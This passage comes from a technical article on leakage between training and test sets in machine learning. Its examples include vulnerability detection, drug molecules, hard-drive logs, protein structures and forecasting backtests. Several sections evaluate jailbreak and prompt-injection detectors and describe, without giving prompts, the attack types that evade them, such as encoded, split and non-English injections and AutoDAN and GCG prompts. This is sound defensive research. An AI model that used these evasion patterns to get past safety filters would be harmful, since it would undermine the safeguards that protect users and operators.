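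AUC avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the share of positives. A developer who needs F1 can resample the later test set until it has the same class mix as the random one.

In another experiment, Bullough and colleagues removed the many flaws that already had an exploit when they were disclosed, which lowered F1 from 0.406 to 0.046. As a similar control, they removed positives at random until the class mix was the same, which lowered F1 to 0.170. About two thirds of the fall therefore came from having fewer positives, and the rest from losing flaws that were easier to predict.

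The remaining 0.23 of the fall under the time-ordered split could come from drift, siblings or both. When the researchers retrained the model every six months, its F1 was 0.558, about halfway between the other two scores. This suggests that drift played a part, although these tests also covered earlier years, when the class mix may have differed. The researchers didn't search for near-duplicate flaw descriptions.

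### PrimeVul and several changes at once

The fall is hardest to explain when researchers change the split along with the rest of the dataset. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PrimeVul, a dataset for models that detect vulnerable functions in code. StarCoder2, a language model for code, had an F1 of 68.26% when the researchers trained and tested it on the older BigVul dataset. The same trained model scored 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training it on PrimeVul instead raised its F1 there to 18.05%.

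| | BigVul | PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|
| "Vulnerable" labels that proved correct in a manual check | 25% | 86% or 92%, depending on the labelling method |
| Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in training | 12.7% | 0% |
| Split | Random | By commit date, with each commit kept whole |
| F1 of StarCoder2 when trained and tested on the dataset | 68.26% | 18.05% |

The two datasets differ in their labels, duplicates and splits, so nobody can assign the 50-point fall to one cause. Exact copies explain only a small part of it. Even if StarCoder2 recognised every copied function in BigVul, removing the copies would lower the share of vulnerable functions it caught by at most 12.7 points. Edited copies and functions from the same commit could account for more of the fall. Ding and colleagues found many commits that fixed the same flaw in several functions, and the random split had scattered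 those functions across the training and test sets.

BigVul labels every function changed in a security fix as vulnerable, including functions changed for other reasons. A model could therefore do well on BigVul by learning which functions tend to change in security fixes, without learning to find flaws.

Vulnerable functions are also much rarer in PrimeVul's test set than in BigVul, at 695 of 25,911 (2.7%). Having so few positives would lower F1. Ding and colleagues ruled out the imbalance as a cause because giving errors on vulnerable functions up to 40 times as much weight in training helped only slightly. But reweighting affects only how the model learns, so it doesn't remove the test set's effect on F1.

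A cleaner experiment would use PrimeVul throughout and change only the split, first assigning functions at random, then keeping each commit's functions together, then ordering the commits by date.

Even then, the mix of flaws would differ between training and test data. Frontzkowski, Iannone and Scandariato (2026), in *Two Views, One Fix*, examined PrimeVul while testing GraphT5, a model that repairs vulnerable code. Out-of-bounds writes, in which a program writes outside its allotted memory, made up less than 7% of the training data and more than 16% of the test data. Mishandled exceptional conditions rose from under 4% to over 10%, and the shares of most other types also changed.

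GraphT5 reproduced the developer's fix exactly for 23.1% of the test flaws in a combination of BigVul and CVEfixes, but for 5.4% in PrimeVul. The increase in the share of out-of-bounds writes explains very little of this drop. Across three test sets, GraphT5 fixed 13% of these flaws and 19% of all flaws, so a nine-percentage-point increase in their share would lower the overall rate by about half a point. Similar shifts in other flaw types could together explain more of the drop. A developer can check this by scoring each type separately and averaging the scores with the same weights for both test sets.

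Frontzkowski and colleagues also tested two general-purpose language models without training them on any of these datasets. GPT-4o fixed 5.3% of the flaws in the combined dataset and 7.9% in PrimeVul, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 8.0% and 9.1%. Neither did worse on PrimeVul, so a harder test set probably doesn't explain GraphT5's low score there. The relation between the training and test data is a more likely cause, but siblings and drift both remain possible explanations. This check is useful whenever there is a suitable model that hasn't been trained on the dataset, but it is weaker here because both language models may have seen the test code in pretraining.

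### Similarity to the nearest training example

A developer without reliable cluster labels can group test examples by their similarity to the nearest training example and score each group separately. The figures below are invented to match the 0.92 and 0.76 in the two-by-two comparison.

| | Random split | Time-ordered split |
|---|---|---|
| Test examples with a near-duplicate in training | 75% | 5% |
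| Accuracy on those examples | 96% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 80% | 75% |
| Overall accuracy | 92% | 76% |

Accuracy falls mainly because far fewer test examples have a near-duplicate in training. Among test examples without one, accuracy falls by five points, which is the effect of time. If accuracy on those examples were the same under both splits, near-duplicates would explain almost the whole fall.

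*Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation* (Almendra and Falcao, 2026) used similarity to make a two-by-two comparison. Its 14 datasets came from ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their measured effects on proteins. These data contain clusters because chemists often develop a drug by making many small variants of one molecule. The task was to predict whether a molecule is active, meaning that a low concentration of it strongly affects a given protein.

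The researchers removed every test molecule whose similarity to a training molecule was 0.60 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1, rather than keeping clusters whole. They scored the models by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

| | All test molecules | Only molecules without a near neighbour in training |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.72 | 0.48 |
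| Split by publication year | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Near neighbours account for a fall of 0.24 and time for another 0.33. Under the split by year, 0.04 of the leak remains. The similarity filter removed 86% of the random test set but only about 10% of the later one. To check whether the smaller test set had caused the fall, Almendra and Falcao also scored the models on a random sample of the same size and got an MCC of 0.73.

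Filtering also changed the class mix. By the paper's counts, 38% of the molecules in the random sample were active, compared with 19% of those that passed the filter. MCC, like F1, depends on the class mix. A model that classified 87% of active and 87% of inactive molecules correctly would score 0.73 with the first mix and 0.65 with the second. Perhaps a third of the 0.24 drop is therefore due to the class mix rather than to near-duplicates.

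For the split by year, the researchers checked whether changes in the class mix explained the fall in MCC. The datasets whose class mix changed most did not have noticeably larger falls in MCC, and AUC also fell sharply, from 0.93 to 0.70.

Some of the 0.33 attributed to time may come from weaker similarity between training and test molecules, which the filter did not remove. The typical similarity of a test molecule to its nearest training molecule was 0.75 under the random split, 0.47 after filtering and 0.29 under the split by year, so molecules that passed the filter were still much closer to the training data than most later molecules. Comparing the two splits only on test molecules with similarity in the same range, such as 0.3 to 0.4, would give a better estimate of the effect of time.

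### Are time-ordered splits too pessimistic?

A time-ordered split can make a model look worse than it will be in use. The newspaper model had an F1 of 0.473 in June 2020, but its training data ended the previous autumn. A newspaper that retrained its model every month would have had comments about the pandemic in its training data by April.

Drug discovery provides a direct test of the objection. In *Time-Split Cross-Validation as a Method for Estimating the Goodness of Prospective Prediction*, Sheridan (2013) tested how well several ways of choosing test molecules estimate a model's R² in true prospective prediction, where the model predicts results that don't exist yet. R² measures how closely predicted activity matches measured activity. Random selection gave too high an R², and holding out whole classes of similar molecules gave too low a one. The time-ordered split came closest to the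 prospective R².

A strict form of grouping proved too pessimistic because it made the test harder than the real task. Chemists base new molecules on earlier ones from the same project, so a model in use will often have trained on close relatives of the molecules it has to predict. The test set had no such relatives.

*SIMPD* (Landrum, Beckers and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in 138 drug projects at Novartis. Random splits generally gave a higher AUC than time-ordered ones. Test sets of the molecules with the fewest similar molecules usually gave a lower AUC than the time-ordered split, but in some projects they gave a higher one. The study used the time-ordered score as its standard so, unlike Sheridan's, it can't show whether that score is right.

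Landrum and colleagues also warn against relying on publication dates in ChEMBL. The papers there often come from unrelated research groups, so later molecules may have no connection to earlier ones. Almendra and Falcao's split by year could therefore be harder than predicting the next molecules in a single project, and its MCC of 0.19 could underestimate performance on that task.

In language tasks, even deliberately difficult splits can be too optimistic. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *We Need To Talk About Random Splits*, compared several splits with new samples of text for seven tasks. One split put the longest sentences in the test set, and another, which they call adversarial, chose test examples as unlike the training data as possible. The split by length understated the error on new samples in five of the seven tasks, and the adversarial split did so in four. For example,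 on a scale where 0 is random guessing, a model that labels words by part of speech scored 0.962 under a random split, 0.944 under the adversarial split and 0.927 on new text.

For part-of-speech labelling, the model trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and the new samples came from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, so the source changed as well. For three other tasks, the new samples were later data from the same source, which makes them time-ordered tests. Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all three. The adversarial split overestimated it for classifying news but underestimated it for writing headlines and predicting emojis. Søgaard and colleagues recommend collecting several independent test sets where possible, and using difficult splits only as a substitute.

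*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024) compared random and adversarial splits in 19 languages, using models that divide words into meaningful parts. Random splits better predicted the models' scores on new words when those words were a random sample. Adversarial splits did better when the new words were deliberately unlike the training data, with an average error of 0.09 in F1 compared with 0.15 for random splits.

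If a model will handle future data, a developer can check the choice of split after deployment by labelling a sample of new examples and comparing the model's score on them with the test score from each split.

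## Clusters that continue past the cut-off date

A time-ordered split works well for clusters that last only a few days. If clusters last longer than the test window, most test examples can still have near-duplicates in the training set.

### How many test examples still have siblings

Suppose, as before, that clusters start at a steady rate and that each one spreads its members evenly over L days. This time the test window, W days long, is shorter than L. A test example dated t days after the cut-off belongs to a cluster that began before the cut-off with probability 1 − t/L. Since t averages W/2 over the window, the share of test examples from such clusters is

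1 − W/(2L).

With a lifespan of 300 days and a 90-day window, the share is 85%. With seven-day clusters and the same window, it was 3.9%.

The share is lower if some clusters last less than L days. It is also lower for small clusters, because the first member of a cluster has no earlier sibling. It is 77% for clusters of five whose members are evenly spaced over the 300 days.

A gap of g days reduces the share to 1 − (g + W/2)/L if the test window ends within L days of the last training example.

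| Gap, with 300-day clusters and a 90-day test window | Test examples in a cluster begun before the cut-off |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| 30 days | 75% |
| 90 days | 55% |
| 180 days | 25% |
| 300 days | 0 |

Removing every sibling this way would require a 300-day gap, so the model would be ten months out of date when the test began.

In a large cluster of this kind, the time-ordered split puts on average about 37% of a test example's siblings in the training set, compared with 80% under a random split that uses 80% of the data for training. But one close copy can be enough to reveal the answer, so the score may be only slightly lower than under the random split.

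### Drives and loans with records on both sides

The records of one hard drive or one mortgage behave like a very long cluster. They share an origin and many feature values, and they continue for as long as the drive runs or the loan is open. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* put the cut-off at the 80th percentile of time and found that 95% of drives and 75% of loans had records on both sides.

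To find out how much this raises scores, the audit compares two models on the same test records. The first trains only on drives that do not appear in the test set. For the second, the audit replaces some of those training records with non-test records from the test drives, keeping the numbers of positive and negative examples the same. The audit calls the second model's AUC minus the first's the overlap gap. Since nothing else differs, the gap measures how much a model gains from training on the test drives.

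| Data | Training records from any date | Earlier records only | Earlier records only, with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.032 |
| Hard drives | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.019 |
| Ships | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.013 |

These are averages over 200 repetitions. Training only on earlier records removed less than a third of the overlap gap for mortgages and about a tenth for drives. In the last column, the audit left out all records between the 70th and 90th percentiles of time. Some advantage still remained for mortgages, but its range in the middle 95% of repetitions, 0.003 to 0.065, only just excluded zero. For drives it became too small to distinguish from zero, and for ships it was too small under both date-based splits.

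Leaving a time gap between the training and test data helps little because a drive remains recognisable. In another experiment, a classifier predicted whether two records came from the same drive. Its AUC was 1.000 even when the records were three to six months apart.

The experiment counts every record of a drive that ever failed as a positive example, so a model can predict the label by recognising the drive. The overlap gap would be smaller if the label changed during a drive's life.

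A developer who tests on new drives in a future period needs to split the data by both date and drive, so that training includes neither later information nor data from the test drives.

Training examples from the same cluster as test examples can also make the wrong preprocessing look best. Developers often fill the many missing values in intensive-care records with the patient's last known measurement, which makes a patient's records more alike. In an audit of a model that predicted sepsis within 12 hours, filling values this way raised AUC by 0.163 when each patient's hours were split at random between training and test, but by only 0.046 when all of a patient's hours were on the same side of the split.

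### Jailbreak templates that stay popular

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model ignore its safety rules. People share jailbreak templates online, so the same template can circulate for months.

For *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues assembled about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreak prompts came from 76 templates, or roughly 40 prompts per template. The templates had appeared on a website where visitors voted for the ones that worked.

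The researchers simulated daily use by drawing ten templates for each day and adding a different harmful request to each. Half the time, on average, they favoured templates with the most votes so far, and the rest of the time they favoured those gaining votes fastest. A popular template keeps its old votes, so it still appears for months after its peak. The recurrence therefore partly results from the sampling rule, though the votes were real.

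A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. Both figures include attacks from old and new templates, so the detector probably missed more than 5.5% of attacks that used new ones. For example, if half of the later attacks used templates from the first month and the detector caught all of those, it would have missed 11% of the rest.

Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week, using its own predictions as labels for the new prompts. The retrained detector caught 99.7% of attacks while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. The detector trained only on the first month caught 95.8% at the same false-positive rate.

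Testing each week's detector on the following week is a series of time-ordered splits with very short test windows. If templates last 150 days, the formula implies that 98% of test examples come from templates that were already in use. The 99.7% result therefore mostly measures how well the detector catches new uses of known templates.

The same detector did far worse on attacks unlike any in the dataset. The researchers generated 2,800 prompts with AutoDAN and GCG, two programs that write attack text automatically, and the detector caught 9% of the AutoDAN prompts and 12% of the GCG prompts. These attacks look very different from anything a person would write, so a new human-written template would probably be easier to catch. The detection rate on new templates could lie anywhere between these low rates and the earlier, higher rate, and the time-ordered test can't narrow that range.

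Which detector looks better also depends on the test. The researchers built a second system that inserts several harmful requests into a suspected template and checks whether a language model complies. On the dated prompts, it caught 81.5% of attacks with 1% false alarms, while the retrained detector caught 99.8%. But on the automatically generated attacks, the second system caught 40% and 59%, four to five times as many as the retrained detector. Choosing by the dated test alone would therefore have meant picking the system that is weaker against new kinds of attack.

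### Attack types missing from training

Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone puts instructions into a model's input, often inside a document, to override the application developer's instructions. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, built 5,441 artificial prompts to test detectors. Most combine one of 12 tasks, such as summarising or translating, with one of 48 short documents and an added harmful or harmless instruction.

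Under a random split, the detector classified every test prompt correctly, and 70.1% of those prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. In another split, Akhi used different documents and different added instructions for training and test, and withheld three types of attack from training: those in encoded text, those that cut an instruction into pieces, and those in languages other than English. Accuracy fell to 75.5%.

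This drop of almost 25 points reflects both new wording and new attack types. The results for each prompt category make it possible to separate the two effects.

| Test prompts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random split | 100% |
| New documents and instructions, familiar attack types | about 95% |
| The same, plus the three withheld types | about 75% |

New wording accounts for only about 5 points, all from harmless prompts in which a document contained an instruction for a human reader. The detector still caught every attack of a familiar type. The withheld types account for the other 20 points. Encoded attacks contributed the most, as the detector caught 18% of them.

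The 70.1% is weaker evidence of leakage than it appears, because harmful and harmless prompts share the same opening task descriptions, so recognising the opening does not reveal the label. Akhi does not list those descriptions among the parts that differ between training and test, so familiar wording may slightly raise even the 95%.

Akhi added 24 examples of two new attack types, encoded and divided, to the training set and tested on the remaining attacks of those types together with the harmless prompts. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. It was 97.6% when the test attacks used different templates from the 24.

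A new type of attack usually begins with a few early examples. If the cut-off in a time-ordered split falls just before them, the detector may miss most attacks of that type in the test period, but if it falls a week later, the detector may catch nearly all of them. Two reasonable cut-offs can therefore give very different scores for the same detector.

The improvement came with more false alarms, which the main test did not measure. Before training on the 24 examples, the detector correctly passed 92% of harmless prompts in encoded text, and afterwards only 9%. The training set contained no harmless encoded prompts, so the detector had learned to treat encoding itself as an attack. A detector may score well on a familiar family by recognizing only the form of its prompts, so the test set should include harmless examples in the same form.

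Shire and Kim (2026) handled siblings more systematically in *PIDS-Bench*. Many of their 35,000 prompts are paraphrases or disguised versions of an earlier example, so they put all versions of one example into the same part of the split. One detector still had an F1 above 0.98 on the test set. But it wrongly flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts on security topics from other public collections. Because Shire and Kim chose these prompts to be difficult, ordinary users would see fewer false alarms.

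Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training set nearly eliminated false alarms on 600 test prompts written for the benchmark, but many remained on the prompts from public collections. Keeping paraphrases on the same side of the split removes one kind of similarity between training and test data, but prompts that follow the same writing guidelines can still resemble each other even if none is a copy.

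### Protein structures released after the cut-off

Structural biologists have directly measured how closely later test examples resemble earlier training examples. Several programs, including AlphaFold3, predict how a small molecule such as a drug binds to a protein. Developers often test them on structures released after the training cut-off date.

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off of four cofolding programs, and searched for the most similar training structure to each. Their similarity score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a similar molecule sits in a similar position in a similar pocket of the protein. For 75% of the molecules, the closest training structure scored above 50. Developers had checked for leakage using similarity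 thresholds that missed many of these matches.

All four programs did worse as similarity to the training structures fell. To check whether the unfamiliar structures were simply harder, the researchers also ran a physics-based program, which they gave the protein's true shape. It did about equally well at every level of similarity, which suggests that familiarity explains most of the other programs' decline. For the most familiar structures, copying the molecule's position from the closest training structure and adjusting it slightly came close to AlphaFold3's results.

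The pattern remained when Škrinjar and colleagues kept only one structure from each cluster, so it did not depend on a few large clusters, one of which contained 171 structures of a single coronavirus enzyme.

Moving the cut-off later made the test easier. The training data for Boltz-2, a newer program, ran up to June 2023 and included more than 25,000 additional structures. More of the later test structures then had a close match in training, but the program was not noticeably better on unfamiliar ones. In a field like this, a later model's overall score can rise simply because more of the test set resembles its training data.

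*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* reports more favourable results for three programs tested on new structures of one viral enzyme, Mac1. The programs placed 90% to 92% of the molecules in the right part of the enzyme, compared with 80% for a conventional physics-based program. The study concludes that the three programs can accurately predict the positions of molecules unlike those in their training data. These results are compatible with the larger benchmark, because finding the right area is easier than predicting the exact position, and the protein itself was already well known.

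### Keeping siblings apart

The simplest remedy is to remove every test example with a close neighbour in the training set. This leaves the model and its training data unchanged, but the test set can become very small. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a hosted version of the protein benchmark, groups 2,073 test structures by their similarity to the training data. Only 182 have a similarity score below 30, and 76 have one below 20. For a program that succeeds half the time, the 95% margin of error is 2.2 percentage points on the full set, 7.3 on the 182 structures and 11.2 on the 76.

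Filtering also changes the kinds of examples that remain. With 300-day clusters and a 90-day window, it would leave 15% of the test examples, all from clusters less than 90 days old. If templates change as people copy and edit them, the test would contain only their early versions. The share of positive examples can also shift, as it did when Almendra and Falcao filtered their molecules.

A developer can instead remove training examples that share a cluster with a test example, as Yadav and Wilson did in one of their tests. This keeps the test set complete, but the model trains on less data than the deployed model will, and without some examples of the patterns most common in the test period.

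Combining a grouped split with a time-ordered one is better for clusters or units that continue almost indefinitely. The developer randomly assigns each drive to training or test, then trains on only the early records of the training drives and tests on only the late records of the test drives. If 80% of the drives and 80% of the time go to training, the training set has about 64% of all records, the test set has about 4%, and the other 32% go unused.

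That is a lot of data to lose, but the test set still contains both old and new drives. Filtering would remove every drive with a record before the cut-off, which is nearly all of them here. The developer can also run the procedure five times, each time with a different fifth of the drives as the test group. This tests every late record once but requires training five models.

The strictest remedy is to hold out whole families, such as all attacks of one type or all examples from one source. This suits a detector that must handle previously unseen kinds of attack. It can also reveal that a model has learned to recognise the source. Fomin trained classifiers of malicious prompts on 18 datasets. Six contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts, so the source alone revealed the label for many prompts. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time.

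Results can vary greatly between families. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, accuracy fell by 25 points on one dataset and by only 1 point on another, compared with a test set from the same source. On a third dataset, a detector built on one language model caught 99% of the attacks, while one built on a smaller model caught none. An average over a few families is therefore uncertain, even if each contains many prompts.

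Holding out families also requires training a separate model for each one, which takes a lot of compute if each run lasts days. Fomin adds that the test is too easy if the datasets were built by similar methods. It can be too hard if the held-out dataset is unlike anything users will send.

Catania, Guerra and colleagues (2022) tried several of these approaches in *Beyond Random Split for Assessing Statistical Model Performance*, using one collection of network traffic and a classifier that detects computers under an attacker's control. Each score is the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) over 25 repetitions.

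| How the researchers chose the test set | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.91 |
| Each recording of traffic kept whole | 0.85 |
| Clusters found by an algorithm kept whole | 0.82 |
| The records least like the rest | 0.75 |

None of these splits used dates. The strictest split does not necessarily give the best estimate of performance in use, as Sheridan found with drug molecules.

### When siblings belong in the test set

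Near-duplicates of training examples should stay in the test set if the deployed system will also encounter such near-duplicates, as when a hospital uses it on patients whose earlier records were in the training data. Removing them would make the test score underestimate the system's performance in that setting.

The training data must still contain only what the developer would have known at the time. The audit of operational logs tested this on the sepsis data. Splitting each patient's hours at random between the training and test sets raised AUC by 0.151 compared with keeping all of a patient's hours in one set. When the training set included only a patient's earlier hours whose outcomes were already known, AUC was 0.007 lower than when each patient's hours stayed in one set.

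Much of the difference comes from the labels. None of the earlier hours with a known outcome was followed by sepsis within 12 hours, so recognising the patient gave the model no sign that sepsis was near. For failing drives, however, earlier and later records have the same label. Whether date order is enough for known units therefore depends partly on whether their past labels predict their future ones.

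Škrinjar and colleagues call accuracy on series of closely related drug molecules an important goal, though in their paper they mainly warn about familiar structures. But a company looking for a drug against a new protein needs good predictions for unfamiliar structures.

Since most systems meet both familiar and new examples, the best approach is to report a separate score for each. If f is the share of familiar examples expected in use, the overall score is

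f × (score on familiar clusters) + (1 − f) × (score on new clusters).

This works for measures that are averages over examples, such as accuracy or the share of attacks caught, but not for AUC or F1.

In Akhi's results, the detector caught all the attacks of familiar types and about 45% of those of withheld types, so its overall detection rate depends heavily on the mix of the two in the test set.

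| Share of attacks that are of familiar types | Attacks caught overall |
|---|---|
| 40%, as in Akhi's test set | 67% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 95% | 97% |

The detector is the same in every row. From the overall figure alone, readers can't tell whether it applies to their own traffic. They need the two separate scores to recalculate it for a different mix.

Developers can estimate f from their logs by measuring the share of each month's examples that have a near-duplicate in earlier months. They should use the same delay as in deployment, because more examples will be familiar if they retrain the model weekly than if they retrain it yearly. If there is no clear line between familiar and new examples, they can report scores for several bands of similarity, as the protein benchmark does, and weight each band by its expected share of examples.

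For attack detectors, an f estimated from past logs is probably too high, because attackers have a reason to write new templates once a filter blocks the well-known ones. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers do not adapt to the detector, and Fomin warns that holding out datasets does not measure resistance to attackers who do. It is therefore sensible to also calculate the overall score for a lower f and to set a separate minimum score for new clusters.

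## When dates do not show what the model has already seen

A time-ordered split assumes that a model could not have learned an example before the date attached to it. This assumption fails if the date is wrong or the material was available earlier in another form. It can also fail when developers fine-tune a pretrained language model, because they rarely know everything it was pretrained on.

### Wrong and coarse dates

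In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of how to test AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026) says a task is a fair test of a given model only if the task first became public after the model's training data ended. The task's own date matters because a benchmark can include tasks that were public before the benchmark was. If a benchmark published in September includes a bug report from May, a model with training data up to June may have seen the report.

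The first public date can be hard to establish. Programmers may discuss a bug in a public chat before anyone files a report, and several websites may host copies of the same commit. Jarmak's own software records the code repository's creation date, which can be years earlier than the bug report. Relying on that date puts some new tasks among the old ones, so a comparison of scores before and after the cut-off tends to understate any leakage.

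Errors in the other direction put material the model may have seen into the test set. In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested whether OpenAI's models recognised passages from technical books. They showed a model each passage with three machine-written paraphrases and asked it to pick the original. They measured how well the model's success rate separated books published before its training cut-off from those published after.

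For GPT-4o, whose cut-off is October 2023, the later group had only five books. The publisher had released draft chapters of two of them before the cut-off. One was officially published in February 2024, but nine of its 16 chapters were online by September 2023. Leaving out the other book raised the AUC from 0.79 to 0.86.

The researchers discovered the drafts after repeating the analysis with false cut-off dates. Some dates later than the real cut-off gave a higher AUC, even though they moved supposedly unseen books into the "seen" group. This check is also useful for other datasets. If a false date separates the data better than the real one, the developer should look into the history of the examples between the two dates.

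News articles sometimes report events late. To build the *OpenForesight* set of forecasting questions, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) had a language model write questions from articles and propose a date for each outcome. They used the earlier of that date and the article's publication date, and reviewed the test questions by hand.

### What a pretrained model has already read

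Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on attack prompts from before March and tests it on prompts from April. If the model's pretraining data runs to June, it may already include forum posts containing the April prompts. The test period must therefore start after both the pretraining data and the fine-tuning data end.

Exposure in pretraining is most harmful when the text includes the answer, as a news report of an election result does. Seeing an attack prompt without a label helps the model less, though a prompt posted in a forum thread titled "new jailbreak" is nearly labelled.

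Removing test items that appear in the pretraining data may not be enough. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It did not rise on a related benchmark, but this is weak evidence because the model scored close to chance there. The researchers estimated that such rewordings naturally make up 4 in 10,000 training items. When they trained the model at that rate, accuracy on the other half of MuSR still rose by 10 to 11 points.

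A developer needs to know when the model's training data ended to choose a safe start for the test period. The specification page for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff" separately, though both are January 2026. The training data cutoff is the one that matters for a split, because a model's training data may include some text from a period even if its knowledge of that period isn't reliable.

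Paleka and colleagues warn that a published cut-off may cover only pretraining, while later training stages use newer data. GPT-4o, which has a stated cut-off of October 2023, normally answered that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. When the prompt said that its cut-off was November, it gave the correct date. This isn't conclusive evidence of newer training data, because newspapers had reported plans for the meeting in October and the answer may have been a guess.

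Outsiders can also estimate a cut-off by testing what a model knows. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and used an algorithm to find dates at which the answers suddenly got worse.

| Model | Sudden drops in knowledge | Developer's stated cut-off | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 and January 2025 | November 2024 | November 2023 |
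| gpt-oss-120b | September 2023 | July 2024 | September 2021 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023 and December 2024 | January 2025 | not given here |

These estimates show how current a model's knowledge is, but they are not safe cut-offs for a split. A drop shows that the model has less knowledge of later events, but its training data may still include text about them. Some models also decline to answer questions about recent events, which can hide their knowledge. *Dated Data* (2024) found that web crawls contain many old versions of Wikipedia pages, which deduplication often misses. A model's knowledge can therefore seem to end well before its training data does.

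The model's release date is a safer choice, because the weights cannot contain anything published later unless the developer updates them. Paleka and colleagues recommend using it, or leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cut-off. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, using the release date excludes more than four months of possible test data. Developers should also check the system prompt and any search tools, since these can give newer information to a model with fixed weights.

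### Test periods that do not stay clean

A company may have had private access to test material before it became public. For example, programmers often fix a security flaw privately and disclose it later. The public date is then accurate, but a model could have trained on the material earlier.

Once a test set is public, later models can train on it. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks that it had helped to create. According to Jarmak, an audit had found that leading models could reproduce details of a solution from the task's identifier alone.

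A benchmark can be clean for one model but contain tasks that another saw in training. Testing each model on tasks published after its own training cut-off solves this problem, but then different models take different tests. To compare two models fairly, a developer can test both on only the tasks published after the later cut-off. Jarmak recommends reporting results on recent tasks, and adding results on a fixed older set only when readers need a long-term trend.

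Another check compares public tasks with similar ones that nobody has released:

inflation gap = score on public tasks − score on matched private tasks.

The gap measures leakage only if the two sets are equally difficult. In one comparison that Jarmak cites, models did about three times as well on SWE-bench Verified as on the control tasks, but the researchers had not shown that the two were equally hard. In a more closely matched comparison using school arithmetic, scores fell by up to eight points on the private set, though many leading models showed little inflation.

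### Leaks in tests of forecasting

In a backtest, a model forecasts past events as if they had not yet happened. A question's presence in a set of resolved questions can reveal its answer, as with the earlier question about civil war in Sudan.

Paleka and colleagues also give the example of a 2021 question asking whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, an age she would have reached in 2026. If the question was resolved before then, the answer must be no. They found that at least 10% of the questions in another dataset were trivial for this reason. Using only questions whose scheduled closing date has passed avoids the problem.

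Questions written from news articles have a related problem, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Few people would think to ask this unless it had happened, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes.

To measure how much such clues reveal, Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news. On one set of four-option questions written from news, it reached up to 80% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. A time-ordered split doesn't remove these clues, because the same process produces the questions before and after the cut-off. On yes-or-no questions from two forecasting platforms, the model reached only 55% and 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Training a small model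 on the questions alone is therefore a way to look for this kind of leak with little compute.

Search results can leak outcomes too. Researchers often let a forecasting model search the web, with a date filter to exclude pages from after a cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested these filters on 393 resolved questions, with the cutoff set to the day each question opened. A language model judged whether the pages contained information from after the cutoff, and its ratings matched human reviewers' on 76% of a sample.

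| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages containing later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one page giving strong evidence of the outcome | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page revealing the answer | 41% | 55% |

They found four ways for later information to get through:

- **Edited pages.** A database of missile tests first published in 2017 included launches up to 2023.
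- **Links to newer articles.** An article from 2016 had a list of related stories, one of which reported a missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, so a model could infer that none had happened.

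Paleka and colleagues point out a subtler leak in how search engines rank pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the city's virology institute, which became widely known only during the COVID-19 pandemic. The ranking may reflect what people cared about later even though the pages can be old and unedited, so checking their dates would not reveal the leak.

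El Lahib and colleagues also measured how leaks affected forecasts, using 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. The model had a Brier score of 0.242 when given only clean pages, almost the same as with no pages at all. The score improved to 0.108 when the model was given only pages that leaked strong evidence. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary use, because leaking pages would be mixed with many clean ones, and for most questions Google returned no page that revealed the answer.

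Searching a fixed archive keeps later edits out of the results. Chandak and colleagues used monthly snapshots of news articles and gave the model nothing from the last month before a question resolved. They also treated the April 2025 release date of the model they trained as its cut-off, and tested it on events from May to August. Even with an archive, the ranking of pages can still reflect later events if the search program was trained on later data. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages by simple word matching or with an older model, though this may give worse results.

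### Plotting scores against release dates

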